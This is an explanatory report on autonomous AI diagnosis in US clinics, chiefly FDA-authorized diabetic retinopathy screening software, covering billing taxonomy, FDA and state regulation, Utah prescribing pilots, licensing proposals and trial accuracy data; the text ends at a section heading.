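# Autonomous AI diagnosis in US clinics: how it is deployed and what human oversight remains

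## What autonomous diagnosis is and where US clinics use it

In autonomous AI diagnosis, software interprets a patient's data and the clinic acts on the result without a clinician interpreting the data first. Its established use in the United States is an eye exam that people with diabetes get in a primary care office. Joseph Smith, who has type 2 diabetes and goes to Tarzana Treatment Centers in Southern California, used to take a bus to an eye specialist, get drops to widen his pupils, and wait a week for the result. Now a staff member photographs both his retinas (the light-sensitive layers at the back of the eyes), software analyzes the pictures, and he gets a result in minutes without an eye doctor seeing the images. According to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*, the Tarzana clinics ran about 700 of these exams in a year, and nearly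 a quarter of them found disease and led to a referral.

People still do much of the work around the software. In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) report that a medical assistant usually takes the photographs, the software writes the report, and a primary care provider with no expertise in eye disease passes the result on. Patients with a negative result return for new photographs the next year, and those with a positive result go to an ophthalmologist, a physician who specializes in eyes. The ophthalmologist never sees the patients whom the software clears, potentially 85 to 90 percent of everyone screened. Hanhart and colleagues also qualify the word "autonomous" because, although no physician reviews the images at the point of care, the exam is a screening test and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. An expert therefore reviews the false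 alarms, but no expert reviews the missed cases, at least until the next exam.

### Assistive, augmentative, autonomous

The standard US vocabulary comes from the billing system. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, an annex to the codes with which US clinicians bill for their services (Current Procedural Terminology, or CPT), sorts medical software by what it puts out and what part that output plays in care:

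- **Assistive** software brings out clinically relevant data. It computes no score or classification and draws no conclusion, and a physician has to interpret the data and write the report.
- **Augmentative** software computes something new from its input, such as a risk score or an index, but does not interpret it independently.
- **Autonomous** software computes such measures and also generates a clinically meaningful interpretation, with no physician taking part while it does so.

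In both of the lower categories, the software supplies information and the clinician makes the diagnosis. The everyday term "assistive AI" covers both.

The association divides autonomous software into three levels, based on what happens after the software produces an output. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action, and a physician decides whether to follow it. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless a physician stops it, and the software must give the physician a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III, the software starts the treatment or other action itself, and physicians review how it performs, typically over many interventions.

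AAPC's *Ophthalmology and Optometry Coding Alert* classifies the retinal exam as autonomous. Within that class, Level I seems the natural fit, since a clinician still has to make the referral. But a primary care clinician has no retinal reading of their own to compare with the software's, so they decide what to do with the result with little basis for judging whether it is right.

The American Medical Association's coding panel revised these definitions in May 2026, after applicants and reviewers had struggled to tell assistive from augmentative software and physicians had asked when they must interpret an output themselves. The panel has now accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021, according to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Outside the billing system, the terms are still used more loosely. Johns Hopkins Medicine's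 *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes AI eye screening at community primary care sites, but readers cannot tell from "AI-assisted" in the headline whether anyone reads the image.

### When a human looks at the result

A more practical way to sort current US uses is by the moment at which a clinician checks the individual decision.

| When a clinician checks the decision | US use | Who does what |
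|---|---|---|
| Never as routine | Diabetic eye exams in primary care | An assistant takes the photographs, software issues the result, a primary care clinician acts on it |
| At first before it takes effect, later only afterwards | Utah's prescribing pilots | Software decides; physicians check every case at the start and loosen their review in stages |
| Always, but after the visit | Clinics of the company Akido | Software guides the visit through an assistant; a doctor signs off on the outcome afterwards |

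"Never as routine" allows for exceptions, such as a clinic sending a specialist the images that the software could not grade. The Utah pilots change category as they progress. In one, an app diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. While a physician approves each prescription in advance, the app is supervised as closely as an assistive tool. It becomes fully autonomous only when its prescriptions take effect before a physician has seen them. An older Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions and so makes no new diagnosis. Humans were still overseeing that chatbot's decisions in June 2026, with plans to make it fully autonomous, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. Akido's clinics are also a borderline case. If the doctor signs before any treatment starts, the diagnosis is formally the doctor's,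 and the degree of autonomy depends on how much independent thought the doctor gives it before signing.

### Which products work without a reader

The eye-exam group has three products, all authorized by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices. The first was IDx-DR, which was also the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Digital Diagnostics, an Iowa company, won authorization for it in April 2018 and now sells it as LumineticsCore. EyeArt, from the California company Eyenuk, followed in 2020, and the third is AEYE-DS, from the Israeli company AEYE Health. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a mid-2026 review in Retinal Physician, still gave the total as three.

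They are a tiny part of the market for medical AI. The FDA had authorized 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the time of Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of insurance data. Radiology accounts for roughly 70 to 76 percent of such devices, as Gurnani and Kaur (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, report, yet they find that eye care has gone further toward autonomy. They credit its standardized images and well-defined disease endpoints. The FDA's public list does not mark which devices work without a reader, so an obscure exception could sit somewhere in it. The better-known products outside diabetic eye disease all leave the interpretation to a clinician:

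- **Heart and chest.** The codes that the coding panel added for 2025, for AI analysis of electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound, chest images and image-guided prostate biopsy, are all augmentative, as the American Medical Association's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* sets out. So is the analysis that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, which dominates US billing for AI.
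- **Skin.** DermaSensor, a handheld device that the FDA authorized in January 2024, is for physicians who already suspect that a spot is cancer, and its labeling tells them not to rely on it alone.
- **Other eye disease.** Most tools for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people, assist a physician, as Hanhart and colleagues found. A system from Google DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital recommends urgent or routine referral across more than 50 retinal diagnoses with 94 percent accuracy, but it has no FDA clearance.

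General medical chatbots are even further from autonomous use. The Spokesman-Review reported that, as of June 2026, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practice medicine. The eye exams are compatible with that rule because each answers one narrow question. But Aaron Lee, a retina specialist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that software looking only for diabetic damage could miss a choroidal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye, that a doctor might have noticed.

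### The disease and the missed exam

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* (Riedl, Birner and Schmidt-Erfurth, 2025) divides it into two main stages. In the non-proliferative stage, small vessels bulge and bleed, and doctors grade the damage as mild, moderate or severe. Patients at this stage usually notice no symptoms. In the proliferative stage, poor blood supply causes the retina to grow abnormal new vessels, and nearly half of untreated patients develop a detached retina or bleeding inside the eye. Swelling at the center of the retina can blur vision at any stage. The cleared eye systems report disease only when retinopathy is "more-than-mild," so a patient with mild damage gets the same result as a patient with none.

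Retinopathy is common among people who have had diabetes for many years. Riedl and colleagues put the rate at 80 percent after 15 years of type 1 diabetes. In the United States, an estimated 9.6 million people have retinopathy, and it is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors can treat it with lasers and injections into the eye, and better control of blood sugar can often prevent it. Hanhart and colleagues cite an estimate that systematic screening prevents 95 percent of the vision loss. These benefits depend on examining the retina while the patient still sees well, which is the reason to examine people regularly even if they have no symptoms.

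Many people with diabetes do not get a yearly eye exam. About 60 percent do, the chief scientific and medical officer of the American Diabetes Association told KFF Health News, and the rate can be as low as 35 percent in those aged 21 or younger. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 validation paper on AEYE-DS, reports that more than half of the roughly 40 million Americans who need the exam miss it. Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline*, an insurer's coverage document, cites US rates from 11 to 71 percent, with lower rates in underserved and minority populations. That wide range suggests the studies looked at very different patients. The national figures imply that 15 to 20 million people or more go without an exam in a given year, though not all of them are overdue, because the diabetes association accepts an interval of up to two years in type 2 diabetes.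 The obstacles are a shortage of eye doctors in parts of the country, the need for a second appointment, transportation, and the loss of a day's pay.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures describe how well such a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. A patient deciding how far to trust a result needs the predictive value, which is the chance that a positive (or a negative) result is correct in the population that takes the test.

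The trial behind LumineticsCore's authorization found 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, but the share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 people tested have more-than-mild retinopathy, the software flags 87 of them and misses 13. Of the 900 without the disease, it clears 816 and wrongly flags 84. A positive result is then correct for 87 of 171 patients, or 51 percent, while a negative result is correct for more than 98 percent. If 250 of the 1,000 had the disease, about three in four positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. In practice, Hanhart and colleagues report positive predictive values from 12 to 51 percent where 10 to 15 percent of patients have the disease, which means at least about half the patients who test positive there do not have referable disease.

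### How many patients it reaches

The best evidence on use comes from claims under CPT 92229, the billing code for a retinal exam that software reads at the point of care. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a cohort study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that searched the records of 62 US healthcare organizations. Among nearly 5 million patients with diabetes, the researchers found 3,440 uses of the code from 2021 through 2023 and calculated that 0.09 percent of patients with diabetes had received the exam. The rate was nearly flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while the use of older forms of remote imaging, in which a human reads the photographs, nearly tripled. More than 80 percent of the patients who had the AI exam were from the South, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter for other kinds of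 eye imaging. The sample does not represent the whole country, and the count leaves out exams that clinics did not bill under 92229.

Insurance data show a similar order of magnitude. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that 104,769 people in Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, received a service with an AI billing code in 2023. The retinal exam was among the five most used of these services from 2018 to 2023, but it ranked behind an electrocardiogram service that reached almost 40,000 people, so it reached fewer than that. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, counted 14,133 AI services among 16 million commercially insured adults over the same six years. The coronary scan analysis made up 10,575 of these, leaving at most 3,558 retinal exams.

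All these counts stop at 2023, and use has probably grown since. In Pajerowski's sample of claims, the number of patients receiving any of 48 AI-coded services in a month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025, though the sample does not show how many had an eye exam. Pajerowski also found that 92229 arguably has the widest insurance coverage of any AI code. But coverage is a poor proxy for use, because more than 200,000 provider organizations had contracts that would pay for services on the list and only about 1,000 providers a month billed for any of them.

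The only figures for the number of sites come from the manufacturers. Digital Diagnostics told KFF Health News, apparently in early 2024, that its system was in roughly 600 sites, and Hanhart and colleagues cite a later company figure of more than 1,000 clinics. AEYE Health reported "low hundreds" of providers. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* relays a later AEYE Health press release announcing a wider rollout through the Epic medical records system. Eyenuk declined to give KFF Health News a number. Even if each of Digital Diagnostics' 1,000 clinics did 700 exams a year, as many as all of Tarzana's clinics combined, they would examine 700,000 people, fewer than 2 percent of Americans with diabetes.

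## Checking that the law allows it

A US clinic that acts on a software diagnosis depends on two kinds of permission. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the software as a medical device, and for what use. The states decide who may practice medicine, and so who may diagnose a patient or write a prescription. The FDA's permission has been enough for the eye systems, because a licensed clinician still orders the exam and acts on the result.

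The FDA's authorization keeps that clinician involved. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page from a consultancy that republishes FDA documents, contains the agency's summary of its 2018 decision on IDx-DR, the system now sold as LumineticsCore. Federal law allows the system to be sold only by a physician or on a physician's order, and physicians are supposed to review the results and advise patients about referral. A state medical board that investigated such a clinic would find a licensed clinician using a lawful test, much as with a laboratory blood analyzer, so the state would not need to waive any licensing rule.

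A chatbot that questions a patient, names the condition and issues a prescription does what state law reserves for license holders. Because it diagnoses disease, its operator must also comply with federal device law. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Utah, in its agreements with AI companies, promises only not to enforce certain state rules. Federal law still applies, including the FDA's authority over devices and the federal prescription requirement for drugs.

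### How the eye systems got through the FDA

IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, filed a De Novo request with the FDA in January 2018 and got an answer three months later. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predecessor on the market and whose risks the FDA thinks it can control without the full approval process for the riskiest products.

The decision also created a category, the "retinal diagnostic software device." It belongs to Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk tiers, and every product in it must meet the "special controls" listed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A company must document its algorithm and how the camera hardware affects performance. It must measure sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values in clinical testing, under the conditions in which clinics will use the product. It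 must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. It must offer operators a training program and test whether it works. The labeling must warn that the product gives only a screening diagnosis, that follow-up care is critical, and that clinics must not use it to look for other diseases.

The FDA reviews the system before it goes on sale, and the safeguards at the visit are a trained operator and a referral. None of these controls requires a clinician to look at the images.

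The company must also set down in writing, in advance, the level at which a technical change could affect safety or effectiveness. Any change to IDx-DR above that level requires a new filing before the changed version goes on sale. Digital Diagnostics made such a filing when it replaced the component that judges image quality, and the FDA cleared the new version in June 2022 with the same indication, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

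Later companies had an easier path because a newcomer to an existing category can use the 510(k) process, which requires showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations in the category since 2018, counting updates. EyeArt obtained its first in August 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022. The most recent authorization came on July 2, 2026, when the FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR from iHealthScreen, a New York company that had used IDx-DR as its point of comparison. This brought the number of products to four, one more than the mid-2026 count in Retinal Physician.

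The four products do nearly the same job. EyeArt differs most because it gives a separate result for each eye and reports whether the disease has reached a "vision-threatening" level, as the FDA (2023) describes in its clearance of the current version.

### One indication, line by line

A product's indication for use states what the FDA has authorized it to do, and for whom. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the current wording for LumineticsCore, which is broken down below.

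| Line | Inside the indication | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Health care providers | Patients testing themselves |
| Age | 22 or older | Anyone aged 21 or younger |
| Diabetes | Patients with a diabetes diagnosis | People whom a clinic wants to screen for diabetes |
| Prior eye diagnosis | No earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | Anyone with known retinopathy, even mild |
| Disease level | More-than-mild retinopathy | Mild retinopathy, glaucoma and all other eye disease |
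| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Every other camera |

Digital Diagnostics also excludes patients who are pregnant, have certain diagnoses such as macular edema, or report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct. Staff therefore have to ask some questions before they take a photograph.

The age limit excludes young patients, the group with the low exam rates mentioned earlier. The exclusion for prior diagnosis removes patients over time. Once an ophthalmologist confirms retinopathy in a patient who tested positive, that patient is permanently outside the indication and needs an eye specialist for later exams. A patient with mild damage that the software reports as negative remains eligible unless someone else diagnoses retinopathy. The wording can also change between versions of a product. EyeArt's 2020 indication excluded only patients with a prior diagnosis of more-than-mild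 retinopathy, but the 2023 indication excludes those with any retinopathy diagnosis. A clinic that still works from its old paperwork could be testing patients whom the current indication excludes.

The indication's camera requirement matters most when a clinic buys equipment. If a clinic replaces a broken Topcon with another model, every LumineticsCore exam on the new camera falls outside the indication. EyeArt's clearance covers two Canon models and the Topcon. AEYE Health's clearance (FDA, 2024) covers the Topcon and a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora. iPredict-DR works only with iCare's DRSplus. A clinic that already owns a camera may therefore have little choice of software.

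A clinic does not break the law merely by using the system outside its indication. Federal law generally lets clinicians use a lawfully marketed device "off label" when they judge that it suits the patient, although the manufacturer may market it only for the stated use. But off-label use normally relies on the clinician's own expertise, and a primary care clinician who cannot read a retina lacks that expertise. If the clinic examines a 19-year-old, the authorization provides no evidence that the result is reliable. It is safer to refer that patient to an eye specialist, especially since departing from the label may also affect payment and liability.

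### What the FDA leaves unregulated

A good deal of clinical software needs no authorization at all. In 2016 Congress took some "clinical decision support" out of the legal definition of a device, and the FDA sets out its reading of that exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. It is not binding, but it shows where the FDA intends to enforce the law. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of the following conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full:

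1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The eye systems fail the first condition because they analyze photographs of the retina. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include any picture that software analyzes for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. An ordinary selfie would count if an app used it to diagnose a rash.

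The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction goes beyond a "recommendation," so software that produces one fails the third condition. But the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For instance, a program may suggest one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, or offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. In these examples, a professional considers the suggestion and makes the decision. The policy does not cover an antibiotic program that also analyzes spectroscopy data to identify the infection, or a program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

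Software that replaces the clinician's judgment remains a device because the exemption depends on someone who can catch a mistake. The FDA refers to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions. They may follow bad advice or fail to act because the computer did not prompt them. Urgency makes this worse because the clinician has no time to examine the reasoning, so the FDA does not exempt software for time-critical decisions. Software that advises patients directly, with no professional in between, always meets the definition of a device, although under older policies the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

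Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the agency was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that a day after the first release of the revised guidance, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The January 29 version still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

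Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA approval before could now reach clinics without it. This change loosens the rules for assistive tools but does not let an autonomous exam bypass the FDA. The risk to oversight is more gradual. Ranji, in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, expects that wider use could increase automation bias and leave new clinicians less skilled at routine work. A doctor who accepts a tool's single suggestion in hundreds of cases without disagreeing still legally makes the decision but provides little check on the tool.

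### Where a prescribing app stands

Nolla Health's acne app in Utah illustrates how far a prescribing product is from qualifying for the exemption. According to Holland & Knight, the app scores acne severity from facial images taken at five angles and selects a prescription treatment from a restricted list. It therefore analyzes medical images, deals directly with a patient, and makes a decision, whereas exempt software only makes recommendations. Under the FDA's guidance, each of these features seems to make the app a device, and Utah cannot change that by agreement.

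It is harder to say whether the FDA will act against such products. Ranji noted in January 2026 that software that performs clinical tasks in place of clinicians would seem to be a device, but that the agency had not yet tried to regulate Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in the state's older pilot. This inaction is weaker protection than a clearance, because the FDA can still decide to act and has not judged whether the product works.

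State law outside Utah varies, and a clinic has to check its own. Holland & Knight counts about 40 states that have passed legislation on how far providers can use AI in clinical care. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell their patients they are using it. A Texas clinic that runs the autonomous eye exam would have to read the software's report and disclose its use, though on a plain reading of the law nobody has to grade the photographs again. Illinois went further the same year and barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy.

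States can also use their existing licensing laws. In 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro announced a lawsuit against Character.AI, alleging that the company's chatbot illegally presents itself as a licensed medical professional, The Spokesman-Review reported.

### A license for the AI company

Utah holds back enforcement for one company at a time. The Cicero Institute, a think tank funded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to create a permanent license. Its model bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, is a ready-made text that legislators can introduce in their own states. According to The Spokesman-Review, the institute planned to push for the bill in state legislative sessions later in 2026.

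The license would go to a company, as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", and the company would count as a health care provider under state law. It would need coverage equivalent to malpractice insurance, and would have to tell patients when AI is treating them and preserve their right to human review. A licensed physician would serve as its medical director and oversee safety procedures, but would not have to approve each case.

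The bill sorts AI by how much it does on its own. Software that only provides information is exempt, and so is most software that makes suggestions. "Supervised autonomous" AI diagnoses or treats patients while a licensed human can still intervene. "Fully autonomous" AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision of each case, and needs the highest level of license. That level is available for every category of illness, including critical and time-sensitive conditions, where the FDA is most worried about people relying on software.

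A new Board of Autonomous Medical Practice would issue the licenses. The governor would appoint its eleven members and could remove them at any time. The bill reserves one seat for a licensed physician. The board would have to decide on each complete application within 90 days. Any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market would need a two-thirds majority, or eight of the eleven votes. New companies could start with a two-year provisional license under state supervision, during which the bill would cap the damages patients can recover for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering.

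Software that diagnoses patients directly would still fall under the FDA's definition of a device, even though the institute describes the bill as treating AI as a "provider" rather than a "device." A state cannot exempt a product from federal law by renaming it. The bill's findings partly reflect this limit, describing the state license as complementing federal oversight "where applicable." The bill could also add a requirement where none exists today. Its definition of a clinical AI service includes interpreting a specific patient's images and covers software that companies market as making clinical decisions independently. Read literally, that definition might include an autonomous eye exam, which clinics now run without a license for the AI.

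### Federal bills and programs

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has authorized the software. For a company like Nolla, the bill would remove doubt about whether software can count as a prescriber under federal drug law, but the company would still have to convince the FDA that its product works.

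The administration has moved faster than Congress, mostly by offering money and easing procedures. It plans to offer more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI that can deliver cardiovascular care, The Spokesman-Review reported. A patient who phones with symptoms of a heart attack might then speak to a chatbot. The plan appears to be the program at ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, that Goodman and Morgan expect to bring more autonomous products to market. The FDA has also set up a fast track for digital health products, including chatbots, and a companion program pays for AI-powered wellness apps. These seem to be the programs that Holland & Knight calls TEMPO and ACCESS. The firm points out that such programs largely don't address who may deliver care and under what supervision.

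Amy Gleason, who advises the health secretary on AI, said in an interview quoted in The Spokesman-Review that the administration is working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors. She said officials compare the process to the decades self-driving cars took to get from test tracks to city streets. For now, a company can get federal help to build a conversational AI doctor, but there is no settled federal route for letting one practice unsupervised.

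### Should states license AI at all?

Supporters of licensing AI point first to patients who cannot get care. Rural hospitals are closing and specialists are scarce, and the Cicero Institute argues that the resulting delays are already harming patients. It also argues that AI will enter medicine whatever legislators do, so they can only choose whether it operates inside or outside the regulated system. This argument has some merit, because the health research group KFF estimates that about a third of Americans already ask chatbots for medical guidance. A license would at least give injured patients an insured company to sue.

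Many doctors answer that widespread use is a poor reason to grant more authority. Some say that chatbots already break medical licensing laws by giving casual advice. If so, a state could enforce its existing laws, as Pennsylvania is trying to do. These doctors also doubt that software that passes medical exams can manage real patients. In a study that The Spokesman-Review describes, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had 1,200 volunteers play patients and consult chatbots built on models from OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots identified the condition correctly 34 percent of the time. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure is weak evidence about products on sale today. But those models may still face the problem the study exposed, which is that patients leave out or misdescribe things a doctor would notice or ask about. A licensing board would have to test products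 on real conversations rather than rely on exam scores alone.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, concerned that the AI would authorize refills without adequate clinical oversight. The board wrote to regulators that "there is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization." Doctors elsewhere also say that AI may misdiagnose patients and erode clinicians' judgment.

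The agencies running the pilot declined to suspend it. The Cicero Institute replies more generally that professions use licensing to protect their income. Its model bill explicitly rules out that purpose, and the two-thirds vote is meant to enforce this. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, because Lonsdale is also a main funder of Certuma, a startup that wants to build the first FDA-approved independent AI physician. The voting rule would also make a restriction just as hard to pass when there is good evidence of danger as when a profession is protecting its income.

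Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects pilots like Utah's to produce valuable data on which tasks AI can safely take over. He also expects that people will at some point trust AI more than it deserves, and that some patients will probably die as a result.

How useful the pilots are as tests depends on whether anyone notices the AI's errors. Adam Meier, the Cicero Institute's health policy director, points to robotaxis, which reached city streets only after years of testing. But a car crash is obvious at once, whereas a patient with a missed diagnosis may go home and see another doctor months later. Goodman and Morgan raise a similar concern about AI that works alone and calls a human only for difficult cases. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at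 the office. They argue that AI is poor at recognizing when it needs help, and that companies may have little incentive to improve this unless regulators insist. The Cicero bill makes failures to escalate a case and serious near misses reportable, but a company can report only the ones it finds.

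## Judging the accuracy evidence

The FDA authorized the eye systems largely on the basis of trials in which each manufacturer compared its software's results with expert readings of better images of the same eyes. In the main trials of the three longest-established products, the software detected 87 to 96 percent of the disease it was designed to find. How well those figures carry over to an ordinary clinic depends on details the percentages don't include, such as what the software does with a photograph.

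### From photographs to a result

IDx-DR, the system now sold as LumineticsCore, first checks whether it can read the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors that examine focus, color balance, exposure and whether the picture covers the right part of the retina. If the photographs fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the area covered or the picture quality, and can try again.

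IDx-DR then searches for the visible signs of retinopathy: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), hemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). It has a separate detector for each, and the developers trained these detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the findings into a single result for the patient. If that result crosses a threshold the company set in advance, the software reports that it detected more-than-mild retinopathy. Otherwise, it reports that it did not.

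Other systems rely more on patterns that a neural network learns from labeled photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) describes EyeArt as a combination of several networks, each trained for a particular classification task. Its developers trained it on 375,000 images. AEYE Health describes its method only as a novel form of deep learning. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that lesion detectors carry less risk of racial bias because a hemorrhage is a sign of the disease in any patient. That is a sensible reason for the design, but the detectors only work on photographs that pass the quality check, and the pass rate may differ between groups.

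All three companies set the threshold at "more-than-mild" disease, which means level 35 or higher on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) severity scale, or swelling at the center of the retina. The term is confusing because level 35 counts as mild on the ETDRS scale but moderate in the international classification. The threshold is based on the risk to the patient. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) puts the three-year risk of developing proliferative disease at 18.5 percent for untreated patients at level 35 or above, and at no more than 1.8 percent for those at level 20 or below.

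| System | Images per eye | Cameras | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | 2 | Topcon NW400 | More-than-mild disease, per patient |
| EyeArt | 2 | Two Canon models, Topcon NW400 | More-than-mild and vision-threatening disease, per eye |
| AEYE-DS | 1 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora (handheld) | More-than-mild disease, per patient |

Taking a second photograph of each eye gives the software another chance to find damage, but also another chance to raise a false alarm. When AEYE Health tested its system both ways, sensitivity rose from 93.0 percent with one image per eye to 94.7 percent with two, while specificity fell from 91.4 to 88.6 percent, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics (2022) republishes.

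### The pivotal trials

The pivotal trials of all three systems, the main studies that the companies submitted to the regulator, followed nearly the same plan. An operator photographed the patient's eyes for the software. A certified photographer then widened the pupils with drops and took four wide-field stereo images of each eye. Expert graders at an independent reading center scored those images without knowing the software's result. Their scores became the reference standard, the answer that counted as correct.

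| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January to July 2017 | April 2017 to May 2018 | October 2020 to November 2021 |
| Sites | 10 primary care offices | 15 primary care and eye care sites | 8 hospitals, clinics and research centers, one of them in Israel |
| People enrolled | 900 | 942 | 531 |
| People who remained | 819 analyzed | 893 completed the study | 462 analyzed |
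| Unit of the result | Patient | Eye | Patient |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
| Gradable | 96.1% | 87.4% without dilation, 97.4% with dilation where needed | 99.1% |
| Needed dilation | 24% | 13% | 12% |

The IDx-DR trial came closest to the setting in which clinics now use the software. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If three attempts failed, they gave the patient drops and tried up to three more times. The software correctly flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more-than-mild disease. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more diseased eyes to measure sensitivity. They corrected the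 specificity figure for this enrichment.

*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) reports that EyeArt's specificity rose to 87.8 percent after correction for enrichment. For vision-threatening disease, the system had 95.1 percent sensitivity and 89.0 percent specificity before that correction. The FDA considered a smaller group of 655 people. According to a company release on Business Wire (2020), 380 of them were at seven primary care sites and 275 were at four ophthalmology sites. The trial also provides less evidence about inexperienced operators. Lim and colleagues, who analyzed ten of the sites, write that trained ophthalmic photographers took the EyeArt pictures, although the American Academy of Ophthalmology mentions sites where most operators had no eye imaging experience.

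AEYE Health's 2026 paper, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, combines three studies, all with novice operators. The table gives the results of the desktop study. In another, 317 people from the desktop study had their eyes photographed again with the handheld Aurora, and the software reached 92 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity. A later handheld study screened 365 new people at five US sites and found 93 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity. The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but that total counts the 317 twice, and the studies included just under 900 different people.

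These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the products. The AEYE Health paper presents its 93 percent sensitivity as an improvement on IDx-DR's 87 percent, but only 57 people in its desktop study had the disease, and the software found 53 of them. With so few cases, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The same paper calls EyeArt's diagnostic profile "very similar" to IDx-DR's and criticizes early systems for accuracy below 90 percent, even though EyeArt's sensitivity was above 95 percent. EyeArt's figures also describe single eyes, while the other two trials count a patient as diseased if either eye is.

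The companies also had to meet different thresholds for sensitivity. IDx-DR's maker had to show statistically that its sensitivity was above 75 percent, while the maker of AEYE-DS had to show that its sensitivity was above 82 percent. The lower bound of the confidence interval was 83.3 percent for AEYE-DS and 81.8 percent for IDx-DR, so IDx-DR would have narrowly missed the higher threshold.

### Ungradable images and missing patients

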